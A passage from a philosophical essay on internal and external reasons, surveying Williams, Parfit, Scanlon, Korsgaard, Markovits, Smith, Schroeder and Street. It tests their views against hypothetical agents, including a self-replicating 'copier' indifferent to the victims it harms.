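Parfit's objective reasons depend partly on facts about the agent's mind. A creature whose history had given it different dislikes would have reasons to avoid different sensations. Selection may well explain why burns hurt, but on Parfit's view the reason to avoid a burn is that it hurts, whatever explains the pain.

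### The argument from agony

Parfit's best-known argument is against subjectivism, his name for theories on which reasons depend on what people want, or would want after informed and procedurally rational deliberation. He counts Williams as a subjectivist. The argument has two premises.

1. Everyone has a reason now to want to avoid future agony, and to avoid it if possible.
2. On a subjective theory, a person might have no such reason, because she might have no present desire that avoiding the agony would serve, even after deliberating on all the facts.

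If both are true, subjective theories are false. The case resembles Williams's man who needs medicine and doesn't care about his health, but it is much harder to accept that someone indifferent to their own coming agony has no reason to avoid it. *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* (Sobel 2011) explains why this argument is better than the traditional one, which appeals to reasons to be moral. Many subjectivists accept that people have reason to be moral only if they happen to care about something that morality serves, but it is far less comfortable to say that people have reason to avoid agony only if they happen to mind the prospect.

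Sobel accepts the first premise and attacks the second. Parfit had argued that subjectivists cannot appeal to the dislike that makes a sensation agonising, because a dislike isn't a desire. He held that we can dislike only what we are feeling now but can desire future things, and that desires can be fulfilled but dislikes can't. Sobel answers that these points show only that disliking a pain differs from wanting the state of disliking it to end, so disliking could still be another kind of desire. Subjectivists also have good grounds for giving weight to such dislikes, because they tend to trust attitudes that rest on accurate information about their objects, and nobody is better informed about a sensation than the person having it.

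Parfit puts more weight on the claim that subjectivists can count only the desires a person has now, or would have after deliberating now. Sobel finds this definition surprisingly narrow. Nothing obvious prevents a subjectivist from saying that the dislike a person will feel on Thursday gives her a reason on Monday. Her reasons would still depend on her own attitudes, though not only on those she has now.

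Whether or not the amended theory still counts as subjectivism, Williams could not adopt it without changing his view, because the S from which deliberation starts contains only what can move the agent now. So the argument still works against him even if Sobel is right. But the amendment would not help the copier's victims, because their dislike of what the copier does to them never becomes the copier's own.

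Smith also concludes that everyone has a reason to avoid agony, but he tries to derive this from subjectivist premises. He holds that something is desirable if we would want it when fully informed and rational, and that being fully rational means having a maximally coherent mind. Such a mind has a capacity to believe for reasons and a capacity to realise its desires, and these can conflict, as they do in wishful thinking. Smith suggests that they cohere only in someone who has an overriding desire that nothing interfere with the exercise of either capacity, now or in the future. Agony interferes with both, so every fully rational agent would want to avoid it.

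Parfit had considered an argument of this form and replied that procedural rationality requires hardly any particular aims. Smith answers that Parfit doesn't separate what subjectivists assume from what they can derive. Smith is right that a subjectivist may reach the conclusion without assuming it, but his derivation gives an odd explanation of why agony matters. On his account, it matters because it stops people from thinking and acting well, and he suggests that this may be what distinguishes it from mere pain. If someone reasoned perfectly clearly throughout the worst torment, Smith would have to say that she was only in pain and that the argument didn't apply to her. Parfit would say that she has the same reason as anyone else to avoid the torment, because of what it is like. Smith also extends the overriding desire to other people's capacities, which is a bigger and more disputed step.

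### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Parfit's other famous case, which he introduced in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), concerns a man who cares about the quality of his future experiences in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. On Monday he would choose agony the next day over a slight pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, such as that pain hurts less on them. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

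The case is meant to isolate a preference that is mistaken but involves no ignorance or inconsistency. In an interview with the magazine *Cogito*, Parfit (1995) compared it with the common habit of putting off an ordeal while knowing that delay will make it worse. He said that we have a reason not to postpone the ordeal, because it will be worse, and that its being further away is no reason to postpone it, since distance won't make it any less painful or any less ours.

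Sharon Street, a philosopher who thinks that reasons depend on what agents value, defended the man's coherence in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Chappell (2009) summarises her argument and replies to it in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. Street distinguishes two versions of the story. In the first, the man's preferences change at midnight. He arranges an agonising operation on Monday and tries to escape it on Tuesday, almost as if another agent had taken over his body. The oddity then lies in the conflict between his days. In the second, his preferences stay the same on Tuesdays. Street calls this man Indy, and imagines that some strange evolutionary history has made his species go through a regular psychological cycle. On Tuesdays Indy is as detached from pain as a monk walking on hot coals. Street argues that once we picture him in detail, he no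 longer seems irrational, since he doesn't suffer in the ordinary way.

Chappell objects that Indy is no longer an example of the original attitude. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded the pain. His preferences follow this difference in his experience rather than the day itself. To remove the difference, Chappell offers him a choice. He can suffer intensely on Tuesday, in a machine that makes him believe it is Wednesday so that his usual detachment doesn't protect him, or he can suffer moderately on Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he no longer has the features that made him look sane.

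This shows that Street's version depended on Indy's detachment. It doesn't refute Street, who could accept that a consistent Indy would choose the machine and still deny that he is making a mistake. Parfit never claimed that the man was incoherent. They disagree about whether coherence is enough to avoid a mistake, and the case mainly clarifies that disagreement. If selection had given a whole species this attitude, its members could be reasoning perfectly well on Street's view, while on Parfit's they would all be ignoring the same reason.

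### Scanlon on one's own reasons and other people's

Scanlon's argument in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) begins with ordinary judgements about one's own reasons. A driver sees an injured cyclist and judges that the injury is a reason for her to stop. According to Scanlon, she has accepted a claim and not just noticed an urge to stop. The claim is that the injury counts in favour of stopping for someone in her situation, and it can't be true of her merely because she is who she is. She is therefore committed to thinking that the injury would be a reason for anyone else in a relevantly similar situation. Scanlon calls this the universality of judgements about reasons.

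The same applies to the man who doesn't care about his wife. If we think that her unhappiness would give us a reason to treat her better if we were in his place, we must also think that it gives him one, unless he differs from us in some relevant way. An internalist will say that not caring is a relevant difference. Scanlon cannot rule this out on formal grounds alone. He accepts that some reasons depend on a person's interests, as when someone who loves opera has a reason to buy a ticket and someone bored by it has none. But he denies that concern for one's wife works like a taste for opera. When people ask themselves why her unhappiness counts, they don't find that it counts only if they mind it.

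Williams can agree about what people find when they deliberate, since on Queloz's reading he doesn't require motives to appear in deliberation. So universality alone doesn't refute internalism. But internalists still have to explain why the husband's not caring should mean he has no reason, when most people don't treat their own reasons as depending on whether they care.

Universality also commits people to less than it may seem to. A selfish person who judges that his headache is a reason for him to take an aspirin must accept that your headache is a reason for you to take one, but he need not accept that it gives him a reason to do anything. Scanlon's argument therefore starts from the judgements of people who already recognise moral reasons, and shows what they must say about everyone else.

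In an appendix on Williams, Scanlon adds an argument from the criticisms that Williams allows, such as that the husband is inconsiderate or cruel. These criticisms accuse him of a deficiency, which seems to be that he isn't moved by considerations his critics regard as reasons. We don't think a spectator is deficient for ignoring rules that bind only the players. So if the husband's failure to respond to his wife's unhappiness is a deficiency, her unhappiness must be a reason for him.

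Williams might answer that something can fall short of a standard without having any reason to meet it. A blunt knife is a bad knife, but it has no reason to be sharp. Calling the husband cruel could likewise mean that he falls short of what we want people to be. Scanlon's best reply is that criticism of a person concerns how he judges and decides, which a knife doesn't do. The exchange doesn't force Williams to accept external reasons, but it makes his criticisms of the husband look less substantial than they first did.

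Scanlon reserves the word "irrational" for people whose attitudes conflict with their own judgements, such as someone who concludes that she has conclusive reason to give up smoking but forms no intention to. The husband is not irrational in this sense, because he judges that he has no reason to be kinder and his indifference fits that judgement. Scanlon can therefore agree with Williams that it is a mistake to call the husband irrational, and still hold that he fails to see a reason he has. Parfit would go further, at least where the reason is decisive, and call such a person substantively irrational.

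Scanlon answers the explanatory argument by granting Williams the link between reason and motive. Intentions, hopes and fears are among what he calls judgement-sensitive attitudes, which an ideally rational person comes to have when she judges that there is sufficient reason for them. In *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014), he compares such a person to a chocolate lover, who is generally drawn to whatever she takes to be chocolate. A belief about reasons can therefore explain an action without a separate desire. Williams more or less accepted this in Owen's case, but he doubted that the belief could be about anything except where Owen's deliberation would lead.

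Scanlon takes claims about reasons to be about a relation with four terms, in which a consideration p is a reason for a person x, in circumstances c, to do an action a. Russell, in a review of *Being Realistic About Reasons*, explains that Scanlon regards truths about this relation as irreducible, meaning that they are not truths about the physical world or anyone's psychology and can't be derived from the idea of a rational agent. Scanlon separates "pure" claims, which say that anyone in certain circumstances has a certain reason, from "mixed" claims, which apply them to particular people. One pure claim is that if sliding a hand along a blade causes pain, anybody has a reason not to do it. If this knife would hurt this man, it follows that he has a reason to keep his hand away, which is a mixed claim.

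One example of a pure claim is that if an act would cause someone else agony, that is a reason for anyone not to do it. Scanlon thinks a claim like this can be true as it stands. Williams would add the condition that sound deliberation from the agent's S would lead him to be moved by the other person's agony.

### What follows for the carer, the bargainer and the copier

Neither philosopher discusses these three agents, but their views have fairly definite consequences for them.

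Parfit and Scanlon would say that the partner's illness counts in favour of helping, and would still do so if the carer's affection faded. For Williams, the reason could disappear along with the affection if nothing else in the carer's S supported helping. It makes no difference to Parfit or Scanlon that selection produced the affection, because an evolved capacity can lead an agent to respond to a real reason, and both would say that the carer's capacity does.

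The bargainer has some of the reasons it thinks it has, since the benefits of cooperation are often worth having. When its partner can no longer return its help, the bargainer sees no reason to help, and on both views it is wrong about that. But it is not contradicting itself, because if it judges that only its own losses give it reasons, universality commits it only to thinking that other agents' losses give those agents reasons. Scanlon would say that it fails to see a reason but is not irrational. For Parfit, if the reason is decisive, the bargainer is not fully substantively rational, however well it calculates. If helping would require a great sacrifice, the reason may not be decisive, and an externalist can then say that the bargainer has a reason to help but sufficient reason not to.

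The copier has a reason to stop, because its victims suffer. That reason still applies even though the copier is indifferent, and its indifference is a failure to respond to it.

A second consequence of Parfit's view is that the copier may have no reason to make copies, the one thing it wants to do. On the simple desire-based view, it has plenty of reason to multiply and to harm whoever is in the way. But if a desire gives no reason by itself, the copier has a reason to make copies only if there is something good about there being more of them, or about its life as it makes them, and there may be nothing good about either. Competition explains why the copier has this aim, but that explanation is not a reason to pursue it.

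External reasons still don't apply to everything that multiplies. Scanlon describes a rational creature as one that can recognise, assess and be moved by reasons. A virus can't do this, so it can harm people without having a reason not to. The copier can follow arguments and weigh one plan against another, so an externalist can treat it as an agent that has reasons but fails to see some of them.

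### Whether external reasons are inexplicable

Many philosophers find such reasons mysterious. It is hard to say what makes a stranger's agony a reason for the copier to stop, and Parfit admits that he has little to offer. As he understands them, truths about reasons can't be tested empirically or explained by laws of nature. We can explain some normative concepts by means of others, for example by saying that suffering is bad in the sense that we have reason to prevent it, but we can't explain them in terms that aren't normative. These explanations also end quickly. Many diseases are bad because they cause suffering, but Parfit says that we cannot explain what makes suffering bad.

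Parfit replies that some concepts are too basic to explain in other terms. *Reasons and motivation* (1997), which recommends that we regard all reasons as external, compares normative concepts to those of time and logic, which nobody expects to define in non-temporal or non-logical terms. His later work adds a comparison with possibility and necessity. No law of nature makes a necessary truth true, yet people know some necessary truths. He was also willing to leave a great deal mysterious because he believed that without irreducible normative truths nothing would matter.

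Scanlon tries to make such reasons less mysterious. He argues that statements about numbers, physical objects and reasons belong to different domains, and that each domain's standards settle which of its statements are true, so long as they don't conflict with those of another domain. Mathematicians don't need to find numbers in space to say that there is a prime between 10 and 12. Russell thinks this leaves something out, because Scanlon's standards sometimes seem to determine what is true and sometimes what people are justified in believing, and a justified belief may be false. If the standards only justify beliefs, we still don't know what makes those beliefs true.

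Smith objects that Parfit gives no argument for treating reasons as basic. Reasons for belief can plausibly be analysed as evidence. For example, a suspect's fingerprints on a gun are a reason to believe that the suspect held it because they make that probable. If reasons for belief can be analysed, it would be strange if reasons for wanting and acting could not, since "reason" would then cover unrelated ideas. Smith builds on Judith Jarvis Thomson's proposal that a reason for any attitude is evidence that the attitude is correct. On this view, a reason to trust someone is evidence that she is trustworthy, and a reason to want something is evidence that it is desirable. Smith then explains desirability in his subjectivist way, by what we would want if we were fully informed and rational.

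An externalist can reply that the analysis leaves out what needed explaining. On this view, the fingerprints make something probable, and it is a separate fact that this counts in favour of believing it. Smith would deny that there is a separate fact. Neither side has an argument here that the other must accept, though Smith is right that Parfit mostly asserts rather than argues that the concept is indefinable.

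Internalists also rely on an unexplained standard for sound deliberation, which Lillehammer argued cannot come from the agent's desires. Finlay suggested that a reason explains why an act would be good in some respect. This would make external reasons less strange, because goodness is at least a familiar idea. But Parfit can't adopt this suggestion, because he explains goodness in terms of reasons. For him, to call something good is roughly to say that its nature would give people reasons to want, choose or preserve it.

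### How much the cases prove

Parfit and Scanlon both rely on judgements about cases. Parfit accepts the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's description of people with his view as having little positive to say and defending it mainly by attacking alternatives. Scanlon uses a method often called reflective equilibrium. He begins with judgements about reasons that seem clearly true on careful consideration, looks for principles that would explain them, and revises the judgements or the principles when they conflict. He recognizes that consistency alone isn't enough. Russell reports his example of a man who is convinced, without any evidence, that his name is written on a lunar rock. This conviction may be consistent with everything else the man thinks, so Scanlon also requires the starting judgements to seem true under good conditions for judging.

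However, internalists go through the same process and reach different conclusions. A philosopher may find it obvious that Owen Wingrave has no reason to enlist, and explain this by what Owen cares about. To that philosopher, the claim that the copier has a reason to stop may seem to be the point in dispute. Finlay's reading of Williams adds to the difficulty, because on that reading a claim about reasons puts pressure on someone only by appealing to what he already accepts.

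Parfit's reply about influence and truth applies here too, because a claim that persuades nobody may still be correct. Internalists also rely on cases. Williams's treatment of the petrol depends on it seeming very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink it. But cases carry more weight when people who disagree about the theory agree about them, and only one of Parfit's two main kinds of case has that kind of agreement. Sobel and Smith, who both reject his theory, accept that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, and each tries to show that a subjectivist can say so. Philosophers do not similarly agree that someone who cares nothing for others has a reason to spare them. The copier is a case of this second kind. Parfit hoped that moral disagreement would shrink as people thought better, but he could not count on the philosophers of his time to agree about this case.

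## Internalists who disagree about whether everyone has moral reasons

Internalists also disagree about the copier. Williams would say it has no reason to stop harming others, because sound deliberation from what it wants would not lead it to stop. Other philosophers accept that an agent's reasons depend on its motives but still conclude that everyone, including the copier, has moral reasons.

Internalists can disagree about whether everyone has moral reasons because the claim that an agent's reasons depend on its motives is so loose. As Finlay and Schroeder point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, internalism threatens universal moral reasons only if what moves an agent under the relevant conditions varies with the desires it happens to have. If someone has a reason to act when she would be moved to act under ideal conditions, and everyone would be moved by the same things under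 those conditions, then reasons would depend on motives but be the same for everyone.

Christine Korsgaard, Julia Markovits and Michael Smith each try to show that rationality gives everyone moral reasons. Mark Schroeder takes another route, arguing that some reasons depend on an agent having desires, but not on which desires it has. Sharon Street thinks that what matters to an agent depends on the values it starts with, and that an agent could start with monstrous ones.

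### Being unmoved and having no reason

Korsgaard's first contribution is a 1986 paper, *Skepticism about Practical Reason*. Paul Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, explains that she separates two doubts that people find in Hume. Content scepticism is doubt about whether reason alone can tell anyone what to do. Motivational scepticism is doubt about whether reason alone can move anyone to do it. Korsgaard argues that the second doubt has no force of its own.

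She agrees with Williams that a reason must be able to motivate, but she takes this to mean that it must be able to motivate a rational person, and people aren't always rational. Rage, grief or illness can leave someone unmoved by a good reason. Even with the means-end reasoning that Hume's followers accept, someone may want an end, see an obvious and easy means to it, and still not be moved to take that means. So a consideration's failure to move an agent doesn't show that it is no reason for that agent.

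Her argument, applied to morality, goes like this:

1. A consideration is a reason for an agent only if it would move that agent in so far as the agent is rational.
2. A rational agent is moved by whatever reason demands, so the capacity to be moved in this way belongs to the motivational set, S, of every rational being.
3. So an agent's actual indifference counts against a moral reason only if reason doesn't demand moral conduct in the first place.

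Williams could accept the first two steps, since he left the contents of S open, and then ask what reason demands. The copier can accept the whole 1986 argument and still deny that reason demands anything concerning its victims, because nothing in the argument shows otherwise.

Russell thinks the argument fails even on its own terms. When a flame doesn't light something flammable, we look for whatever interfered, such as damp. Korsgaard can likewise say what interferes with a person's response to reasons, but Russell wants to know how reason produces a motive when nothing interferes. Korsgaard compares this to belief, where we need no special mechanism to explain why a rational person accepts the conclusion of a sound argument. Russell replies that the comparison is weakest on motivation, where Korsgaard most needs it, because a belief doesn't have to set a body in motion.

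The copier makes Russell's objection more pressing. It isn't grieving, ill or enraged, so Korsgaard can't point to any interference. She could say that it lacks the capacity in step 2, in which case it isn't fully a rational being, or that it has the capacity and never uses it. She has to show what reason demands before she can choose between these answers.

### From valuing anything to valuing everyone

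In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard tries to show that everyone has moral reasons by asking what happens when people reflect. An animal that wants something goes after it, but a person can notice that she wants something and ask whether the desire is a reason to act. Until she answers, she can't just go along with the desire. She needs a principle to settle the question, and Korsgaard thinks it must express what she calls a practical identity, a description under which the person values herself and finds her life worth living. Being a friend, a psychiatrist or a member of a religion can all be practical identities. A psychiatrist, for example, keeps her patients' secrets because that is part of being a psychiatrist.

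As Korsgaard says, nothing so far makes the principle a moral one. An agent might treat every passing desire as a reason, or only what serves its interests over a lifetime, or only what all rational beings could agree to. The copier could think of itself as the founder of a line and count whatever extends the line as a reason. Korsgaard argues, roughly as follows, that it can't stop there.

1. A reflective agent can act only on desires that it takes to be reasons.
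2. It takes desires to be reasons in the light of some practical identity.
3. It needs a practical identity because it is a reflective being. Once it sees this, it can go on valuing its particular identity only if it thinks that the needs of such a being matter.
4. So, if it is to act for reasons at all, it must value its own nature as a reflective being, which Korsgaard calls its humanity.
5. Reasons are not private property, and one reflective being's reasons can be reasons for another.
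6. So it must treat the humanity of others as a source of reasons too, and a victim's protest gives it a reason to stop.

Steps 1 to 4 adapt Kant's argument for the Formula of Humanity, his command to treat every human being always as an end and never merely as a means. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard looks back on another 1986 paper, where she first reconstructed that argument. Kant noticed that we take things to be important because they are important to us, and concluded that we must take ourselves to be important.

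The copier can resist this conclusion. It can agree that it would have no reasons if it couldn't reflect, but deny that it must therefore value being reflective for its own sake. Nobody could enjoy opera without lungs, but an opera lover needn't think that lungs matter except as a means. Korsgaard would answer that lungs only make valuing possible, whereas a reflective being is the source of the value. Her answer depends on Kant's view that the goodness of things is not in the things themselves. A copier might believe that copies are worth having whether or not anyone values them. Korsgaard has separate arguments against this realism, but a copier that held it would be mistaken about value rather than inconsistent.

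Step 5 is harder still to defend. Korsgaard concedes that consistency alone can't establish it, just as Scanlon's universality doesn't make your headache a reason for me. So she turns to Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there could not be a language that only one person could in principle understand. To mean something by a word, a speaker must be able to get it wrong, and Korsgaard thinks the same is true of having a reason. She concludes that reasons, like meanings, are shared between people. For example, if you hear someone call your name, you can walk on, but you will be ignoring her and will probably feel like giving an excuse. When a student asks for a meeting and the teacher suggests tomorrow at three, they are working out together what to do.

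Korsgaard's next case matters for the copier's victims. You are tormenting a stranger, who says, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" Korsgaard thinks you would resent it as well as dislike it, and that in resenting it you would suppose your tormentor had a reason to stop. She argues that since you and the stranger are both people, you must accept that you have the same reason to stop.

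The copier can answer that it would not resent being tormented. It would expect to make fewer copies and would do what it could to get away, without thinking that the tormentor had any reason to let it go. Korsgaard says that her argument never really fails in this way, because anyone who hears the stranger's words as words has already acknowledged that the stranger is someone. The copier does understand the words, but a soldier can understand an enemy's demand that he surrender without thinking that it gives him a reason to. And by her own account, Wittgenstein's argument rules out only a language that a speaker could not possibly teach to anyone else. The copier's reasons pass that test, since it can explain to anybody that harming them will produce more copies.

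Her best defence is that human beings don't seem to need a reason to take one another into account, but do need a reason not to. This describes people well, and the carer too. She imagines an egoist replying that it is only a deep fact about human psychology. The copier has a different psychology, which makes that reply more convincing.

The social character of reasoning can also support the view that some agents lack moral reasons. Brunero's *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons* discusses Kate Manne's proposal that something is a reason for a person only if she would come to recognise it as one after an ideal adviser had reasoned with her. This adviser is well informed, well disposed towards her and the person best able to get through to her. If nobody could get through to the copier, it has no reason to stop on Manne's proposal.

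### Whether the copier values its copies or merely produces them

Korsgaard's argument begins with an agent that takes something to be a reason, and it isn't obvious that the copier does. "It wants only more copies of itself" could describe an agent that thinks copies are worth having and treats the fact that a plan will yield more of them as a reason to follow it. It could also describe an agent that just follows whichever plan yields more copies, without ever considering whether they are worth having.

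Street makes a similar distinction. Walden's *Practical Reason Not as Such* (2018) quotes her explanation of why her theory of reasons starts from valuing and not from desire. Wanting a doughnut is a simple attitude to a single thing, whereas someone who values things sees particular facts as calling for particular responses. For example, they might see a friend's having lent them a car two months ago as a reason to agree to a favour the friend asks now, or someone's youth and inexperience as ruling out a harsh reply.

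If the copier merely produces copies, none of the arguments from valuing apply to it. But on Street's view such a copier has no reasons at all, even to make copies, because reasons come from an evaluative standpoint and it has none. So its victims couldn't accuse it of ignoring a reason, and it couldn't claim that its own reasons outweigh theirs.

Korsgaard doubts that a self-conscious agent could be like this. She uses Harry Frankfurt's term "wanton" for a creature that has no attitudes towards its own desires. She says an animal can be a wanton, but a person can only behave like one, because a person who always acts on the desire of the moment treats that desire as a reason and so has a principle. The copier can follow arguments about its own desires, which suggests that it is like a person in this respect.

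However, knowing about a desire may not stop it from operating. People know that they blink when something flies at their eyes, and they blink anyway. The copier might describe its drive to copy with complete accuracy without ever hesitating to act on it. Korsgaard's claim that reflection puts desire in question is very plausible for human beings, but it would take further argument to show that any mind able to describe its desires must also be able to suspend them.

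Selection doesn't settle the matter. Korsgaard follows Aristotle in thinking that a living thing has the job of keeping itself going and reproducing. In that sense an animal has reasons it doesn't know about, such as a reason to eat because it will otherwise die. She thinks that animals perceive such reasons through pain, and that their cries can oblige us as a person's words can. But she also says that by giving us pain, nature gave us a way to take care of ourselves, not a reason to do so. Similarly, selection may have given the copier an efficient way to make copies without giving it a reason to make any.

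The two copiers are hard to tell apart by watching them. Each would refuse a drug that removed its desire for copies, since taking the drug would mean fewer copies. A better clue might be how each responds when its drive misfires. Suppose a copier learns that a defect makes it produce useless husks, which it has been counting as copies. If it values copies, it has grounds to call this a mistake and correct it. If it merely produces things, it would carry on unless the discovery happened to change its behaviour. The rest of the section assumes that the copier values its copies, because the remaining arguments mostly depend on this.

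### Whether one unexplained end is arbitrary

In *Moral Reason* (2014), Markovits holds that what we have reason to do depends on the ends we already have, but she hopes to show that morality still has authority over everyone. She doesn't rely on the idea that reasons are public. The book's reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* sees clear affinities between her project and Korsgaard's.

Markovits defends her internalism by comparing action with belief. On her account, our reasons to believe things depend mostly on what we already believe and on procedural rationality, the standards for how attitudes should fit together. Sensory experience is an exception, since having an experience of red gives me a reason to believe that I am having it, whatever else I believe. She finds no equivalent for action, no end so uncontroversial that people needn't justify caring about it. Parfit would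 probably say that avoiding one's own agony is such an end.

Brunero challenges the comparison by imagining a physician who prescribes a drug to which her patient is allergic. If she never looked at the chart, we would naturally say that she had reason to believe the drug was dangerous, although nothing she already believed suggested it. If she was thorough and the allergy was undetectable, we don't blame her, and this is a main motive for tying reasons for belief to what a person could have worked out. But indifference does not excuse a physician who knows about the allergy. The copier is like this last physician, since it knows what it is doing to its victims.

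Even if Markovits is right about internalism, she needs a further argument to reach moral reasons. It goes roughly like this:

1. Our reasons depend on our ends and on procedural rationality.
2. It is procedurally irrational to have a collection of unrelated ends, each of which just happens to matter, with no deeper explanation of why they matter.
3. The best explanation is that our ends matter because we matter, and we are the ones who set them.
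4. Other rational agents set ends too, and it would be arbitrary to think that only our own ends matter for this reason.
5. So procedural rationality requires each of us to value other rational agents, and everyone has reason not to treat them as mere material.

The second premise fits human life quite well. Somebody may care about board games, her garden, a football club and the history of Portugal, and have no idea what makes any of them worth her time. Sobel quotes Markovits's charge that there is "something arbitrary and dogmatic" about this. He begins his reply by insisting that we distinguish the charge of self-contradiction from other complaints. A person with a jumble of ends may lack a satisfying account of them without contradicting herself.

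The copier values everything as a means to making copies, so its ends are more systematic than almost any human being's. It can therefore accept that ends should fit together but deny that a single end needs a further explanation. Markovits's best answer is that one unexplained end is just as arbitrary as fifty. The copier would still have to explain why it values copies of itself rather than copies of its neighbour or piles of gravel. If it answers "because they are copies of *me*", it comes close to the third premise, since it is now explaining the value of its end by its own importance. It will then need to say what makes it more important than its victims.

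But the copier may decline to give any explanation, and point out that Markovits also stops somewhere. She explains the value of ends by the value of the agents who set them, and her explanation ends there. She can say that this is a better stopping place because it makes sense of many different ends at once, including those of other people. That gives someone with many ends a good reason to accept it, but an agent with only one end has nothing to unify, unless it already cares about making sense of what other agents value.

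### Whether full information would make everyone agree

Smith's argument in *The Moral Problem* (1994) takes an agent's reasons to depend on what it would want if it were fully rational.

1. A person has a reason to do something if she would want herself to do it if she were fully rational.
2. To be fully rational, she would need all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and desires that form as coherent and unified a set as possible.
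3. All fully rational agents would want the same things to be done in the same circumstances, whatever they wanted to begin with.
4. They would want people to do what morality requires.
5. So everyone has a reason to do what morality requires.

The third premise is the distinctive one. Smith supports it partly by considering how people argue about reasons. If I say there is reason to keep a promise and you deny it, we take ourselves to be disagreeing about one question. If each of us were talking only about where our own desires would lead, we would have nothing to disagree about. Smith is also encouraged by the agreement that moral argument has already produced.

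According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Richard Joyce accepts the first part of Smith's account but rejects the third premise. On Joyce's view, the desires a person has after gaining full information and resolving her conflicts depend on the desires she started with. The copier, for example, already knows whom it hurts and how much, and it has no conflicting desires to resolve. It can therefore claim, without incoherence, to have been through Smith's process and come out unchanged.

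If rational agents would not converge, that would be worse for Smith than for Williams. Williams can say that the carer has reasons to help others and the copier has none. Smith thinks we presuppose convergence when we talk about reasons, so without it nobody would have any reasons at all. On his view, a single coherent and fully informed copier would leave the carer with no reason to help its sick partner.

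Smith's best reply uses the example of a successful criminal who thinks he has reason to get rich whatever the harm to others, and who keeps this opinion although nearly everyone disagrees. Smith accuses him of intellectual arrogance, since he gives his own judgement more weight than he has grounds to give it. This is a fair criticism of someone who claims to know what there is reason to do. But the copier need not claim that any rational agent would want to copy, and it can give up that opinion while still wanting to copy.

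Human agreement is also weak evidence of what the copier would want. Humans share an ancestry and a way of life, which could explain why their considered desires are alike even if rationality alone would not make them so. Smith's later argument about agony starts from a coherent agent's concern for its own capacities. The copier may well have that concern, since it needs its capacities to make copies. To extend the argument to the copier's victims, Smith has to show that it would be arbitrary for an agent to care about its own present and future capacities but not about those of others. The copier could reply that its future self will go on making copies of it and that its victims won't.

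### Reasons that any desire would explain

In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), Schroeder defends a version of the simple desire-based view, often called Humean, without trying to show that all rational agents would come to share the same desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry mentions him as someone who holds this view but does not accept that a reason must be able to move the agent under some ideal conditions.

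Schroeder starts with two men, Ronnie and Bradley, who are invited to the same party. Ronnie likes dancing and Bradley hates it, so the fact that there will be dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley. Schroeder thinks this fact is the whole reason, though many people would say that the reason also includes Ronnie's desire to dance. He treats the desire as a background condition, which explains why the fact is a reason for Ronnie. So Schroeder's Humean can agree with Hooker that someone who gives to famine relief should be thinking about the famine and not about her own desires.

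This distinction makes the following argument possible:

1. A fact is a reason for someone to do something if it helps to explain why doing it would promote something that she wants.
2. An act promotes what she wants if it makes it somewhat more likely, and it need not be an efficient way of getting it.
3. Some facts, including facts that matter morally, would help to explain why an act promotes what someone wants whatever it is that she wants.
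4. So these facts are reasons for everyone.
5. The weight of a reason doesn't depend on how strong the desire behind it is or how well the act promotes it.
6. So moral reasons can be weighty for everyone, including people who care little about what morality protects.

The second step has the odd result that people have reasons to do almost anything. Schroeder accepts that there is a reason for you to eat your car, since it contains the iron your body needs. He thinks this sounds false because when we say there is no reason to do something, we usually mean there is no reason worth mentioning. The fifth step stops these tiny reasons from mattering much and allows others to matter a great deal. For Schroeder, the weight of a reason depends on how much weight it is correct to give it in deliberation, and the standards of correctness are the same for everyone who deliberates.

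The suffering of the copier's victims might help to explain why stopping would promote its copying, since creatures in pain fight back, warn others and make poor partners later on. If so, their suffering is a reason for the copier to stop, and its desire for copies is a background condition. Schroeder could count this as a moral reason as the term is used here, although a critic will suspect that it is the copier's advantage redescribed. Schroeder would answer that the reason doesn't depend on this particular desire if the suffering would be a reason whatever the copier desired.

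The copier's best move is to reject the third step. A victim might be unable to resist or tell anyone, and might never be of any use to the copier. In the story, harming this victim produces more copies than sparing it. It is hard to see how sparing it would promote copying even slightly, and one such case is enough to show that not every set of desires supports the reason. Schroeder can reply that the standard for promotion is very low, and that there may be some connection we haven't noticed. His case is stronger for reasons to believe what is true, because true beliefs are useful for nearly any purpose. His moral argument is best read as showing that a desire-based theory could allow for universal moral reasons, while leaving open whether the necessary connections exist.

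The copier could also grant that it has a reason but say that the reason is trivial. Schroeder has a better answer to this than other Humeans, because on his view a reason can be strong even if its connection to copying is weak. But he then has to explain why the shared standards of deliberation should favour the copier's victims. Even if he can, the copier may still be unmoved, since he doesn't claim that a reason has to move the person who has it. In this respect his copier would be closer to Parfit's than to Williams's.

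### The ideally coherent Caligula

Street thinks that the copier could be right about its own reasons. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes her definition of constructivism about reasons. On this definition, what makes something a reason for an agent is that the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of the agent's other judgements about reasons. Korsgaard is also a constructivist in this sense, but thinks that some moral judgements withstand scrutiny from every possible standpoint. Street, who calls herself a Humean constructivist, denies this and thinks that human beings have similar reasons because they happen to share a nature and circumstances.

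Street illustrates the point with an imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula, borrowed from Allan Gibbard. This Caligula values torturing people for fun. He has made no factual mistakes and his values are perfectly coherent, so however long he reflects, he finds nothing in his outlook that counts against torture. Street concludes that he has conclusive reason to torture people. She defends the coherence of this eccentric, as she does that of Indy, who does not mind pain on Tuesdays.

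The same is true of the copier that values its copies. It judges that a plan's yielding more copies is a reason to carry it out, and all its other judgements agree. So on Street's view it has no reason to stop harming others, and it has conclusive reason to continue whenever that serves its ends. Williams's view has a similar consequence, but Street states it more openly.

The Philosophical Disquisitions blog post *Objectivity and Truth* (2010) sets out three responses to Caligula. Kantians think no such agent could exist. Humeans think he could exist and could have reason to torture. Realists agree he could exist but say he would still be acting wrongly. According to the post, Ronald Dworkin argues that realism must be the most plausible view because only realism supports the firm conviction that torture is wrong always and everywhere.

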